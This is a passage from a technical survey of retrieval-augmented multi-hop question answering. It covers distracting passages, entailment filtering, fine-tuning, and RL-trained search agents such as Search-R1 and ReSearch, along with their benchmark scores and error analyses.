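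An unfinished run earned half a point on StrategyQA and nothing on 2WikiMultihopQA, so 17.2 of StrategyQA's 52.7 points came from questions the model never answered. It was right in about 54% of the StrategyQA runs it finished.

Random passages therefore lowered scores on the two datasets in different ways. On questions where the model finished, it scored about 6 points lower with random passages than when answering from memory on 2WikiMultihopQA, and about 13 points lower on StrategyQA. Unfinished runs account for roughly 11 of the 14.5 points lost on 2WikiMultihopQA, but for less than half of the loss on StrategyQA. A rule that made the model stop searching and answer might have recovered much of the loss on 2WikiMultihopQA, but less of the loss on StrategyQA.

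Fermi problems also have a baseline above zero. In Kalyan and colleagues' earlier tests, always answering 1,000 scored 0.22, or 22 on this scale. Llama scored 27.7 from memory, which is not much better, and 22.1 with random passages, which is about the same. A model this weak at estimation may be unable to use good passages even when they contain the right numbers, so the flat Fermi score is weak evidence about implicit questions in general.

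### Where the reasoning went wrong

To find out how irrelevant passages caused errors, Yoran and colleagues read 240 cases in which the model had scored well from memory but scored lower with a low-ranked or random passage. They read 40 cases for each kind of passage on each of Natural Questions, 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA, all with the mixed prompt.

In 73% of the cases, the passage had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Most of the other StrategyQA cases, about 30% of the StrategyQA total, were questions where the model, working from memory, had used a bad decomposition that happened to end in the right yes or no. The passage changed those answers but didn't disrupt any sound reasoning. On Natural Questions with low-ranked passages, 34% of the new answers were acceptable but had been marked wrong because the scoring was too strict.

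For the real errors on multi-hop questions, the researchers checked whether the model had gone wrong in a sub-question or in the answer to one:

| Dataset | Passages | Where most errors arose |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Low-ranked | Intermediate answers (68%) |
| StrategyQA | Low-ranked | Intermediate questions (77%) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Random | Intermediate questions (60%) |

Each percentage is based on at most 40 cases, so it could be off by about 15 points. The difference between the first two rows is still too large to be due to sampling error.

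It also fits the difference in wording. One 2WikiMultihopQA question asks where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died. The wording makes the first sub-question obvious, so a weak passage causes errors when the model answers that sub-question. Isabella's father was Charles I, Duke of Bourbon, and her husband was Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy. A passage about her marriage could lead a model to pick the wrong Charles and then look up where he died.

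The StrategyQA question "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?" doesn't mention weight, so the model has to infer that it should compare the animal's weight with what a person can lift. If it has just been given a passage about Schwarzenegger's films, its next sub-question may also be about films, and the search will then return more passages about them.

Explicit wording gave the plan some protection against related passages but less against random, unrelated ones, which could disrupt even explicit plans. This disruption may be connected with the loops, since a model that can't find an answer in the passage may keep generating the same question.

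Copying from the passage explains only some of the errors on Natural Questions. With low-ranked passages, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time. With random passages, it did so only 37% of the time, so in most cases the unrelated text had made the model produce a wrong answer from memory.

### Filtering out passages that don't support the answer

The first remedy that Yoran and colleagues tested leaves the model unchanged. It relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure is:

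1. The model answers the question twice, once with passages and once from memory.
2. A much smaller model, with 407 million parameters, compares the retrieved passages with each sub-question and its answer, and with the final answer.
3. If it judges every one of them to be entailed, with a probability of at least 0.5, the system keeps the answer that used the passages.
4. Otherwise the system falls back on the answer from memory.

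One question was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, and the search returned a passage about an actor named Jason who played a character called Cooper. The passage doesn't support any answer to the question, so the filter should reject it. Without a filter, the passage led Llama to answer incorrectly, although it could answer correctly from memory.

With passage-free examples, the filter had these effects:

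| Dataset | Memory only | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 27.7 |

The filter removed all the damage from random passages, but also two thirds of the benefit of good passages on 2WikiMultihopQA and more than half of it on Bamboogle.

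To see why, Yoran and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability of entailment. With top results, 83% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions had a probability below one third, yet retrieval still improved scores on those questions by 12 points. They then read 25 examples per dataset in which the probability was low but the passages had led to a correct answer. In about half, the small model was wrong and the passages did support the answer.

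In at least a third of the remaining examples, the model's answer or decomposition was right but didn't follow from the passages alone. A model can combine a passage with facts from its training. For the Radiohead question, a passage might name Thom Yorke as the singer, and the model might supply his date of birth. The passage helps by giving the bridge entity, but the filter would reject it because no retrieved text gives the date.

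Requiring support for every step makes the filter even stricter. If each of three correct steps had an independent 80% chance of passing, all three would pass only 51% of the time.

On StrategyQA the filter worked mostly by turning retrieval off. Even with top results, the probability was below one third for 96.2% of questions. The search had probably often missed the evidence, but a low probability doesn't prove that, because a StrategyQA question usually ends in a comparison that no passage contains. A passage with the rhino's weight and another with Schwarzenegger's best lift would supply the facts needed to work out whether he could lift the animal, but neither would contain the answer.

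### Fine-tuning on good and bad passages

The second remedy trains the model to cope with irrelevant passages. It needs examples with correct sub-questions and answers, which Yoran and colleagues generated automatically:

1. GPT-3 wrote a decomposition for each training question, with an answer to every step, and without using any passages.
2. For 2WikiMultihopQA, a program kept only decompositions that contained the dataset's own intermediate answers. StrategyQA had no such check available, so GPT-3 wrote five decompositions per question, and the program kept one only if all five reached the correct answer.
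3. Each step became a separate training example. The program attached a top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability.
4. Llama-2-13B learned to write the correct next step whichever kind of passage it saw.

In a manual check of 50 decompositions per dataset, about 90% were correct for StrategyQA and over 95% for 2WikiMultihopQA. The training sets had only 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and 414 from StrategyQA, and each model trained in under four hours on one GPU.

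For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the same decompositions without passages and another with only top results. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| Dataset and test passages | Trained without passages | Trained with top results | Trained with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, none | 42.2 | – | – |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
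| 2WikiMultihopQA, low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, none | 69.8 | – | – |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

After training on the mixture, the model scored about 70 on StrategyQA with either top results or random passages, the same as the model that trained and answered without passages. Fine-tuning removed the harm from bad passages, but good passages still did not help. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model kept the full benefit of good passages, nearly 25 points, and random ones no longer lowered its score.

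Training on decompositions alone, without passages, accounts for much of the improvement over the original Llama. It raised scores without retrieval by 10.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.2 on StrategyQA. Comparing the mixture with the other trained models is therefore fairer, and its advantage over them is smaller. Averaged over all three training datasets, the mixture beat training with top results by only 0.2 points when the test passages were also top results, but by 3.2 when they were random.

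The researchers also trained a model on 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA together and tested it on the two datasets it hadn't seen. On Bamboogle, it scored 64.7 with top results and 43.6 with random passages, while a similar model trained and tested without passages scored 40.8. On Fermi problems, it scored between 27.6 and 29.2 with every kind of passage, and the model without passages scored 29.3. The pattern carried over to both datasets. However, the original Llama with a good prompt did better on Bamboogle than the trained models, scoring 68.0 with top results and 47.4 without passages.

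### The recipe brings less to newer models

Later researchers have tried the same training on other models. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared it with simpler choices of training passage, such as the top result or a random one of the top 20, and tested each model with the top five search results. On HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B scored 23.3 EM with prompting alone and 36.1 after training on the mixture. But training on top results gave 36.7, random picks from the search results gave 36.0, and passages for other questions gave 35.3.

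These small differences don't contradict the earlier result, because the mixture had helped most when the test passages were random, and Ding and colleagues tested with ordinary search results. They conclude that elaborate training matters less as models improve, citing a narrower gap between the best and worst methods for Llama 3 than for Llama 2.

The training brought no gain over prompting in a replication that used a different measure. Kim and Park (2026), in *SCoNE*, trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with Yoran and colleagues' method and tested them on seven question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA. Llama's average score was 55.14 with prompting and 55.16 after training, and Qwen's fell from 54.79 to 53.72.

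Different scoring may explain why only one of these two studies found a large gain from training. Kim and Park accepted any answer that contained the gold answer. The other study used EM, which marks a full sentence wrong even if it contains the gold answer, so a model can score higher just by learning to give only the name. Some of the 13-point gain on HotpotQA could therefore come from shorter answers rather than better use of the passages.

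The benefit may also be limited to the kind of text a model trained on. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports that training with random distractors didn't necessarily make Llama models more robust in new domains.

### Do newer models show the same contrast?

Yoran and colleagues compared the two kinds of question on a single model, which is now old, with only two datasets of each kind and no deliberately false passages. A later study repeated part of the comparison on somewhat newer models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, gave models supporting passages instead of search results and turned each question into a multiple-choice test with four options, one of them "Uncertain". The accuracy of two models was:

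| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, no passages | Llama-3-8B, gold passages | Qwen2-7B, no passages | Qwen2-7B, gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.8% | 97.8% | 50.2% | 98.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.4% | 79.8% | 22.6% | 78.0% |
| Bamboogle | 32.0% | 87.2% | 31.2% | 94.4% |
| TempQuestions | 50.5% | 91.9% | 40.9% | 94.6% |
| StrategyQA | 58.8% | 73.4% | 42.4% | 67.0% |

Passages added between 41 and 63 points on the first four datasets but only 15 and 25 on StrategyQA. The Google results in the earlier experiment hadn't helped on StrategyQA, which suggests that part of Llama 2's trouble with implicit questions was that the search hadn't found the right evidence. But a gap remained even though Wu and colleagues had kept only questions whose evidence supported the answer, according to an entailment model.

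The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the contrast, because a model can often pick the option that appears in the passage, a shortcut that doesn't work on StrategyQA. Tests by Gao and colleagues in 2026 also showed that newer models are much better at drawing conclusions from supplied facts.

Wu and colleagues classify TempQuestions as implicit, like StrategyQA, yet its scores rose as much as those of the explicit datasets. This fits the earlier observation that a question can indicate a time by naming an event instead of a date and still state the steps needed to answer it. Stating the steps seems to matter more here than giving a date.

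The experiment also included off-topic text alongside the gold passages. For Llama-3-8B, this lowered accuracy on StrategyQA by 5.0 points but raised it on 2WikiMultihopQA by 7.4. Qwen2-7B lost a point or less on both. Llama's gain probably didn't come from the content of the text, because strings of random words raised its score by about as much. No condition used only irrelevant passages, so the results don't show whether such passages can still make newer models lose nearly all of their margin over guessing on StrategyQA.

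Other tests of newer models cover explicit questions but not implicit ones. Kim and Park gave Llama-3-8B the two gold passages for 1,000 HotpotQA questions and added as many as eight distractors. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to between 75.2% and 77.4%, depending on where the gold passages were placed. The loss was modest, but the model always had all the evidence.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, always supplied five passages but raised the share of irrelevant ones from 0% to 100%. The accuracy of older methods, including IRCoT, fell steeply on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because each added distractor replaces a passage that might have helped. The condition with five irrelevant passages is the clearest test of distraction, since a robust model should do as well there as it does from memory. The paper's own system, trained to judge when to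 search and which passages to trust, roughly did so.

One of their examples shows the same kind of error that Llama 2 made with low-ranked passages. The question was when Ole Rynning's father was born. IRCoT retrieved evidence with the correct year, 1778, but the passages also included Rynning's own birth year, 1809, which misled the model.

Larger models cope better with ordinary search results. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on five datasets. They adopted Yoran and colleagues' idea that retrieval should help when it is relevant and do no harm when it isn't. One of their measures is the no-degradation rate,

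$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\big],$$

where $f(q,k,o)$ is the score on question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, $f(q,0)$ is the score from memory, and $Z$ is the number of combinations. It gives the share of cases in which retrieval did not make the answer worse. Every model scored above 75% on this measure and on two others, which test whether answers survive adding more passages or changing their order.

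Even with a high no-degradation rate, the loss can be noticeable, because an answer that was already wrong can't get worse. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory. If its no-degradation rate is 85%, retrieval has spoiled 15 of every 60 correct answers, or a quarter of them. Cao and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would gain 8 points if adding passages never made an answer worse. That estimate is somewhat generous because it uses the best of many attempts, including some that were lucky.

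Their results also suggest that some models rely on written reasoning to handle irrelevant passages. When the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, the GPT and Qwen models became clearly less robust, both on HotpotQA and on questions that need only one lookup.

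## Search agents: finding the evidence and using it

When Yoran and colleagues tested Llama 2, their system ran a search for every sub-question, whether or not the model needed one. A search agent decides for itself when to search. At first, researchers described the search tool in a prompt and relied on the model to use it well. In early 2025, several teams began using reinforcement learning to train models to search. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to its better attempts.

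### Learning to search by trial and error

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training on one question works like this:

1. The model receives the question and an instruction to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer when it needs nothing more.
2. When it writes a query between two special markers, the program pauses it, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text.
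3. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers. A limit on the number of actions keeps it from going on forever.
4. A program compares the answer with the answer key. An exact match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Yoran and colleagues' fine-tuning needed a correct decomposition for every question. This method needs only questions and answers.

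Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, used a version of step 5 that compares attempts with each other. The model tries each question five times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}.$$

Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in that attempt, including its search queries, if $A_i$ is positive, and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. When all five attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so questions that are far too easy or too hard help little.

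An attempt also contains retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. If training treated them like the rest of the text, it would push the model towards producing Wikipedia articles. All three of the best-known projects from this period therefore mask the retrieved text. Let $I_t$ be 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. Apart from terms that keep each update small, Search-R1 then maximizes

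$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\,A_t.$$

The fraction is the current model's probability of writing token $y_t$ divided by the model's probability of writing it when it made the attempt. $A_t$ is positive for tokens that led to better results than expected. The passages still affect what the model writes next, but they add nothing to the sum. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 EM over seven datasets with masking and 34.3 without it.

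The third project is R1-Searcher, by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*. The three differ in their training questions and rewards:

| System | Training questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Exact match |
| ReSearch | 19,938 from MuSiQue | F1, or 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format |
| R1-Searcher | About 8,100 from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA | First for searching at all, then F1, with a penalty for bad formatting |

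R1-Searcher's first stage uses only 350 questions and ignores the answers. Its purpose is to get the model into the habit of searching.

None of these rewards depends on how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess between two films scores as high as a correct comparison of their directors. F1 also gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the correct one. In the earlier question about Edward de Vere's grandfather, an agent that stopped one hop short and named the 16th Earl of Oxford would score 0.86.

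During training, ReSearch's agent was asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. It searched for his name and got passages about a different Martín Ramírez, who died in 1963. It wrote that it had made a mistake, added "political party" to the query, and decided from the new results that Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party. A third search gave the winner, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Nobody had taught the model to correct its searches this way. But the excerpts Chen and colleagues print from the results mention the Labor Party and other Mexican politicians, not Pech, so the model may have guessed the country, and it would earn the full reward even if it had.

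### MuSiQue and the usual tests

All three teams tested their agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue. Each MuSiQue question joins two to four single-hop questions into a chain. For example, one question is which county Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. Dane, a racing driver, was born in Eldon, Missouri, which is in Miller County. The question is explicit because its wording gives both steps, and the dataset marks the paragraphs that support each step.

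MuSiQue has fewer shortcuts than the older datasets, as the tests with single-paragraph models showed, but it still has some. Another of its questions asks who wrote "Turn Me On" by the performer of "Happy Pills". The performer is Norah Jones, and John D. Loudermilk wrote the song. If only one of the supplied passages is about a song called "Turn Me On", a reader can find Loudermilk without knowing who sang "Happy Pills".

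The table below gives representative results. The two most recent systems are ExecutionRAG (Wei, Huang and colleagues, *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, 2026) and DetouR (Chen, Shi and colleagues, *DetouR*, 2026). Neither trains the language model. "Contains" means the gold answer appears somewhere in the response, and "judge" means another language model decided whether the response was correct.

| System | Date | Model | Scoring | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
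|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no training | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7B | EM | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| Search-R1 | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7B | EM | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| ReSearch | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7B | EM | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| ReSearch | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7B | Judge | 63.6 | 54.2 | 33.4 | 54.4 |
| ReSearch | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 32B | EM | 46.7 | 44.9 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
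| ReSearch | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 32B | Judge | 67.7 | 50.3 | 38.6 | 67.2 |
| R1-Searcher | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7B | Contains | 65.4 | 63.6 | 28.2 | 52.8 |
| R1-Searcher | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7B | Judge | 75.0 | 65.0 | 31.4 | 54.4 |
| ExecutionRAG | October 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | Judge | 80.0 | 68.3 | 42.8 | – |
| IRCoT with DetouR | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 7B | EM | 45.1 | 38.0 | – | – |

The table doesn't show which system is best. On HotpotQA, scoring the same ReSearch answers with a judge instead of EM changes the result by about 20 points, more than most methods gain. The judges also had different instructions. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher trained on HotpotQA questions, while ReSearch trained on MuSiQue. ExecutionRAG searched a much smaller collection, made from the datasets' own passages. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, too few to distinguish systems that score a few points apart.

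The same method can score very differently in two papers. Jin and colleagues report 13.3 EM on HotpotQA for IRCoT with the 7B version of Qwen2.5, while ReSearch measured 30.3 with the same model and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Search-R1 beat a single search with the same model by 13 to 22 points on each of the four datasets. Reasoning training alone doesn't explain the gain, because a model trained on the same questions without a search engine scored only 24.2 on HotpotQA. The gain over a single search was smaller for the 3B models.

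About a third of the 32B ReSearch model's gain in exact match (EM) over IRCoT seems to come from learning to answer briefly. On HotpotQA, it beat IRCoT by 18.3 points of EM but by only 12.3 points when an LLM judge scored the answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gains were 31.4 and 20.8 points.

These agents use small or old models, and stronger models do better without special training. In the 2026 tests by Jenkins and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash with IRCoT scored 67.8 EM on HotpotQA, though it too searched a small collection.

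### Searching too much and too little

Rewarding only the final answer gives an agent no reason to avoid unnecessary searches, and it penalizes skipping a needed search only if the answer is wrong. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents search for information the model already has (over-searching) and how often they fail to search when they should (under-searching). It tests the 7B versions of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher on the four usual datasets.

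A second language model split each run into steps. For every step with a search, Wu and colleagues took the text the agent had written before searching and had it answer that step from memory. If the answer was the same as the one it gave after the search, they counted the step as over-searching. For every step without a search, they put the same sub-question to GPT-4o. If the agent's answer differed from GPT-4o's, they counted it as under-searching. They also compared the number of searches with the number of hops:

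| | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-searching, share of steps with a search | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Under-searching, share of steps without a search | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| MuSiQue questions with more searches than hops | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| MuSiQue questions with fewer searches than hops | 21.8% | 8.8% |

The first two rows have different denominators, so they don't show that R1-Searcher makes three times as many mistakes of one kind as of the other. Both definitions are also broad. Over-searching includes searches that leave the agent with the same wrong answer it would have given without them. Some searches counted as over-searching were reasonable checks, because the agent can't know beforehand that its memory is right. The under-searching figure includes steps where the agent had already found the evidence but misread it, and cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

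Both agents answered about 32% of MuSiQue questions correctly when they made as many searches as the question had hops, but only 17% when they made more. An agent searches again when it can't find something, which happens more often on hard questions, so the extra searches probably don't cause most of these errors.

Training can somewhat reduce both under-searching and over-searching. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the lowest probability it gave to any token in its search queries, and rewarded a correct answer only if that probability was above 0.4. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced under-searching in a 3B model from 42.0% to 34.7% and over-searching from 21.1% to 19.9%. Average EM on seven datasets rose from 30.9 to 34.4.

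*R1-Searcher++* (2025) adds training that helps the model memorize what it retrieves. It averaged 1.6 searches per question on four datasets, compared with 2.3 for R1-Searcher and 3.4 for Search-R1, and its answers were at least as good on average.

Fixed rules can do worse than either agent. In their DetouR study, Chen and colleagues ran IRCoT with its original stopping rule on the 7B version of Qwen2.5. It answered immediately after the first search on 94.3% of HotpotQA questions and 80.5% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions. Requiring five more searches on every question raised EM by 8.5 and 5.9 points, respectively.

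### Evidence within reach

More searching helps only if the queries are right. One 2WikiMultihopQA question asks where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. An agent's first search returned the article on Nancy Lincoln, which links to her husband, Thomas, but the agent then searched for Joseph Hanks instead.

The DetouR study tested IRCoT, ReAct, Search-R1 and an agent that plans all its queries in advance on 1,500 questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, 53% to 73% of the gold pages that an agent never retrieved were one link away from a page near the top of its results.

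About a quarter of the agents' follow-up queries were almost the same as an earlier one, and these hardly ever found a new gold page. Repetition can also push out good evidence. The model that writes the final answer, called the reader, receives only ten passages, and a common way of merging search results favors passages that several searches returned. With this merging method, the share of 2WikiMultihopQA questions for which IRCoT passed every gold page to the reader peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 10.9 points.

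DetouR replaces a repeated query with a search for a page that an earlier result links to. When it chooses passages for the reader, it gives more weight to those connected by links to the pages named in the question, so it keeps Thomas Lincoln's article. This raised EM by 4.0 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA, with no extra searches or language model calls.

Wei and colleagues offer a different explanation for missing evidence, which they call search drift. The agent loses track of the sub-question it still has to answer. For example, to find out who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper, an agent has to identify Frederick Douglass first. Instead it may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. (The expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. Frederick Douglass's first wife, Anna Murray,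 fits the question equally well.)

ExecutionRAG gives the agent a checklist of open sub-questions. Each search targets one of them, and the agent may answer only when none is open or its search budget runs out. The search engine and collection are the same with and without the checklist, so the agent without it could also have retrieved any passage that only the checklist version finds.

On 1,000 MuSiQue questions with one retriever, wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell from 383 to 274, but total wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. Reasoning errors rose from 8% to 21% of wrong answers, and refusals to answer rose from 12% to 17%. Wei and colleagues conclude that once an agent finds more of the evidence, its main difficulty becomes judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

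The error classification makes this shift look larger than it is. If the checklist agent ticks off a sub-question without the passage it needs, the mistake counts as a reasoning error. The agent without a checklist has nothing to tick off, so the same mistake usually counts as missing evidence. The checklist agent made about 74 more reasoning errors than the other agent. If all of those also lacked a passage, the checklist reduced missing evidence by about 35 cases instead of 109.

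### Reading errors or strict scoring?

The DetouR study also traced where each wrong answer lost its evidence. These figures are for the agents with DetouR's selection of passages but without its new queries:

| What happened | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never retrieved a gold page | About 44% | About 41% |
| It retrieved the page but didn't pass it to the reader | 1.2% | 1.9% |
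| The reader had every gold page and still answered wrongly | 55% | 57% |

The reader scored just 48.8 EM on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3 on HotpotQA when given only the gold pages. Chen and colleagues conclude that further gains depend more on the reader than on finding evidence. But they scored answers only by exact match, so an answer counted as a reading error can be correct but worded differently from the reference answer.

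ReSearch's tests give a rough idea of how common that is, because they scored the same answers by EM and by a judge. They included the model that DetouR uses as its reader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a single search and no extra training:

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 25.8 | 31.9 |
| Judge | 29.5 | 49.6 |
| Share of accepted answers that EM missed | 13% | 36% |

If EM wrongly rejected answers at the same rates in the DetouR study, the reader correctly answered about 56% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 89% of HotpotQA questions when given only the gold pages. This estimate is crude because the prompts differed and the judge may have been too lenient. Still, it suggests that strict matching could account for most of the apparent reading errors on HotpotQA but few of those on 2WikiMultihopQA. The HotpotQA result fits the gaps Vendrow and colleagues found in that benchmark's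 answer key.

The size of the reader also matters. With a 32B reader, average EM for the agents with DetouR rose from 35.6 to 50.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 42.0 to 49.2 on HotpotQA. Some of this gain may again come from tidier answers. Cutting every passage to 600 characters, which the study did to save space, lowered scores by only about a point.

### The weakest link in a long context

A reader can also fail because it overlooks a passage. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 passages, two of them gold, split into a beginning, middle and end of six passages each. They changed only the positions of the gold passages. The main tests used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 multiple-choice questions about invented news events.

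Moving both gold passages to a different part of the context often changed accuracy, but the distance between them hardly mattered as long as they stayed in the same part. On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both passages were at the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one passage in each part, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect, because a reasoning chain fails if the model misses either fact.

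Zhang and colleagues propose that models often fail to notice a passage, even though they could combine it with the other one. To test this, they told the models which two passages contained the answer. Accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the gold passages were at the end, and most of the difference in accuracy between positions disappeared. The hint also lets the model ignore the other 16 passages, which probably makes the reasoning easier too. They therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on the accuracy lost when models fail to notice a passage.

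The effect is sometimes weaker than its name suggests. Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.7% with both passages at the beginning, 28.2% with both in the middle and 30.1% with one in each position. The last score is slightly closer to the average of the first two than to the lower of them.

Their results on 2WikiMultihopQA show a large difference between question types. These are EM scores with both gold passages in the same part:

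| Model | Question type | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Compositional | 34.6 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inference | 28.5 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Compositional | 41.6 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Inference | 30.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Compositional | 39.8 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Inference | 20.0 | 8.1 | 6.2 |

Between the beginning and the end, compositional questions lost 16% to 33% of their score and inference questions lost 57% to 69%. Inference questions probably lost more because they leave out their steps, and so lack the words that the passages use for each relation. Without those words to help it spot the right passages, the model may find evidence harder to notice even after a search has found it.

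### Why several steps can beat perfect evidence

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) found that models can score higher when they search for evidence step by step than when they receive all the gold passages at once. The score with gold passages is therefore not the upper limit on search that researchers often take it to be. The study tested eleven models on chemistry questions with one to four hops, after removing questions that models could answer from memory. When searching, a model also had to revise its working answer and decide when to stop.

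The stepwise version scored up to 25.6 points higher. The gains were largest for models without special training in reasoning and for longer chains. Astaraki and colleagues argue that working stepwise helps because the model deals with one hop at a time, can correct an early mistake before building on it, and never has to take in all the evidence together.

The last reason is the least convincing. The paragraphs averaged 188 tokens, so even a four-hop question came with only about 750 tokens of evidence and no distractors. The loop may instead help mainly by making the model write out intermediate answers. Giving the model the same gold paragraphs one at a time would help separate the two effects.

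Search agents still failed when they missed the evidence for the last hop, followed irrelevant facts, stopped too early, or combined the evidence wrongly despite having all of it. Some newer models skipped the searches and did worse than older ones.

If the chemistry result carries over to Wikipedia questions, the gold-page scores in the DetouR study understate what its reader model could do, because the model had to answer from all the passages at once. An agent using the same model might do better if it worked out each hop as it found the evidence.

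Written reasoning also made models less sensitive to the position of passages. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B scored about as well with 18 passages as with only the two gold ones. Hints about the right passages still added 2.6 to 5.3 points on MuSiQue, so the model must have overlooked some evidence. The thinking mode produced about six times as many tokens on the news questions, and a full run took roughly three hours, compared with half an hour for ordinary models.

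When a model searches in steps, each search delays the answer and adds text to the prompt. DetouR avoids some of this by using links to choose passages for the reader model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this kept all the gold pages for 64.5% of questions, compared with 57.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored each passage separately. On HotpotQA, the two methods were about equal.

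## False, partial and distracting passages in newer tests

Most of the passages in the experiments so far were accurate, even when they didn't help answer the question. Researchers have also tested models on deliberately altered text, to see whether a model can detect a false statement, a gap in the evidence or a plausible route to a wrong answer. These faults call for different responses, and a model that handles one may still fail on another.

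### Four faults in one question

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, discuss a question that asks which county the racing driver Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. Dismore was born in Greenfield, Indiana, which is in Hancock County, so Greenfield is the bridge entity. Here are four ways in which the retrieved text for this question could go wrong:

| Fault | Example | Where it does damage | Right response |
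|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss distractor | A true passage about Tony Stewart, another Indiana racing driver, who was born in Columbus | First hop, if the model takes Columbus for Dismore's birthplace | Ignore it |
| Missing second fact | A passage gives Greenfield as Dismore's birthplace, but none gives Greenfield's county | Second hop | Search again, and abstain if that fails |
| False bridge or answer | A passage has Dismore born in Columbus, or puts Greenfield in Shelby County | The hop that uses the false fact | Look for another source and report the conflict |
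| False chain of reasoning | A text reasons that Dismore was born in Columbus, that Columbus is in Bartholomew County, and that this is therefore the answer | Both hops and the conclusion | Check each link and report the conflict |

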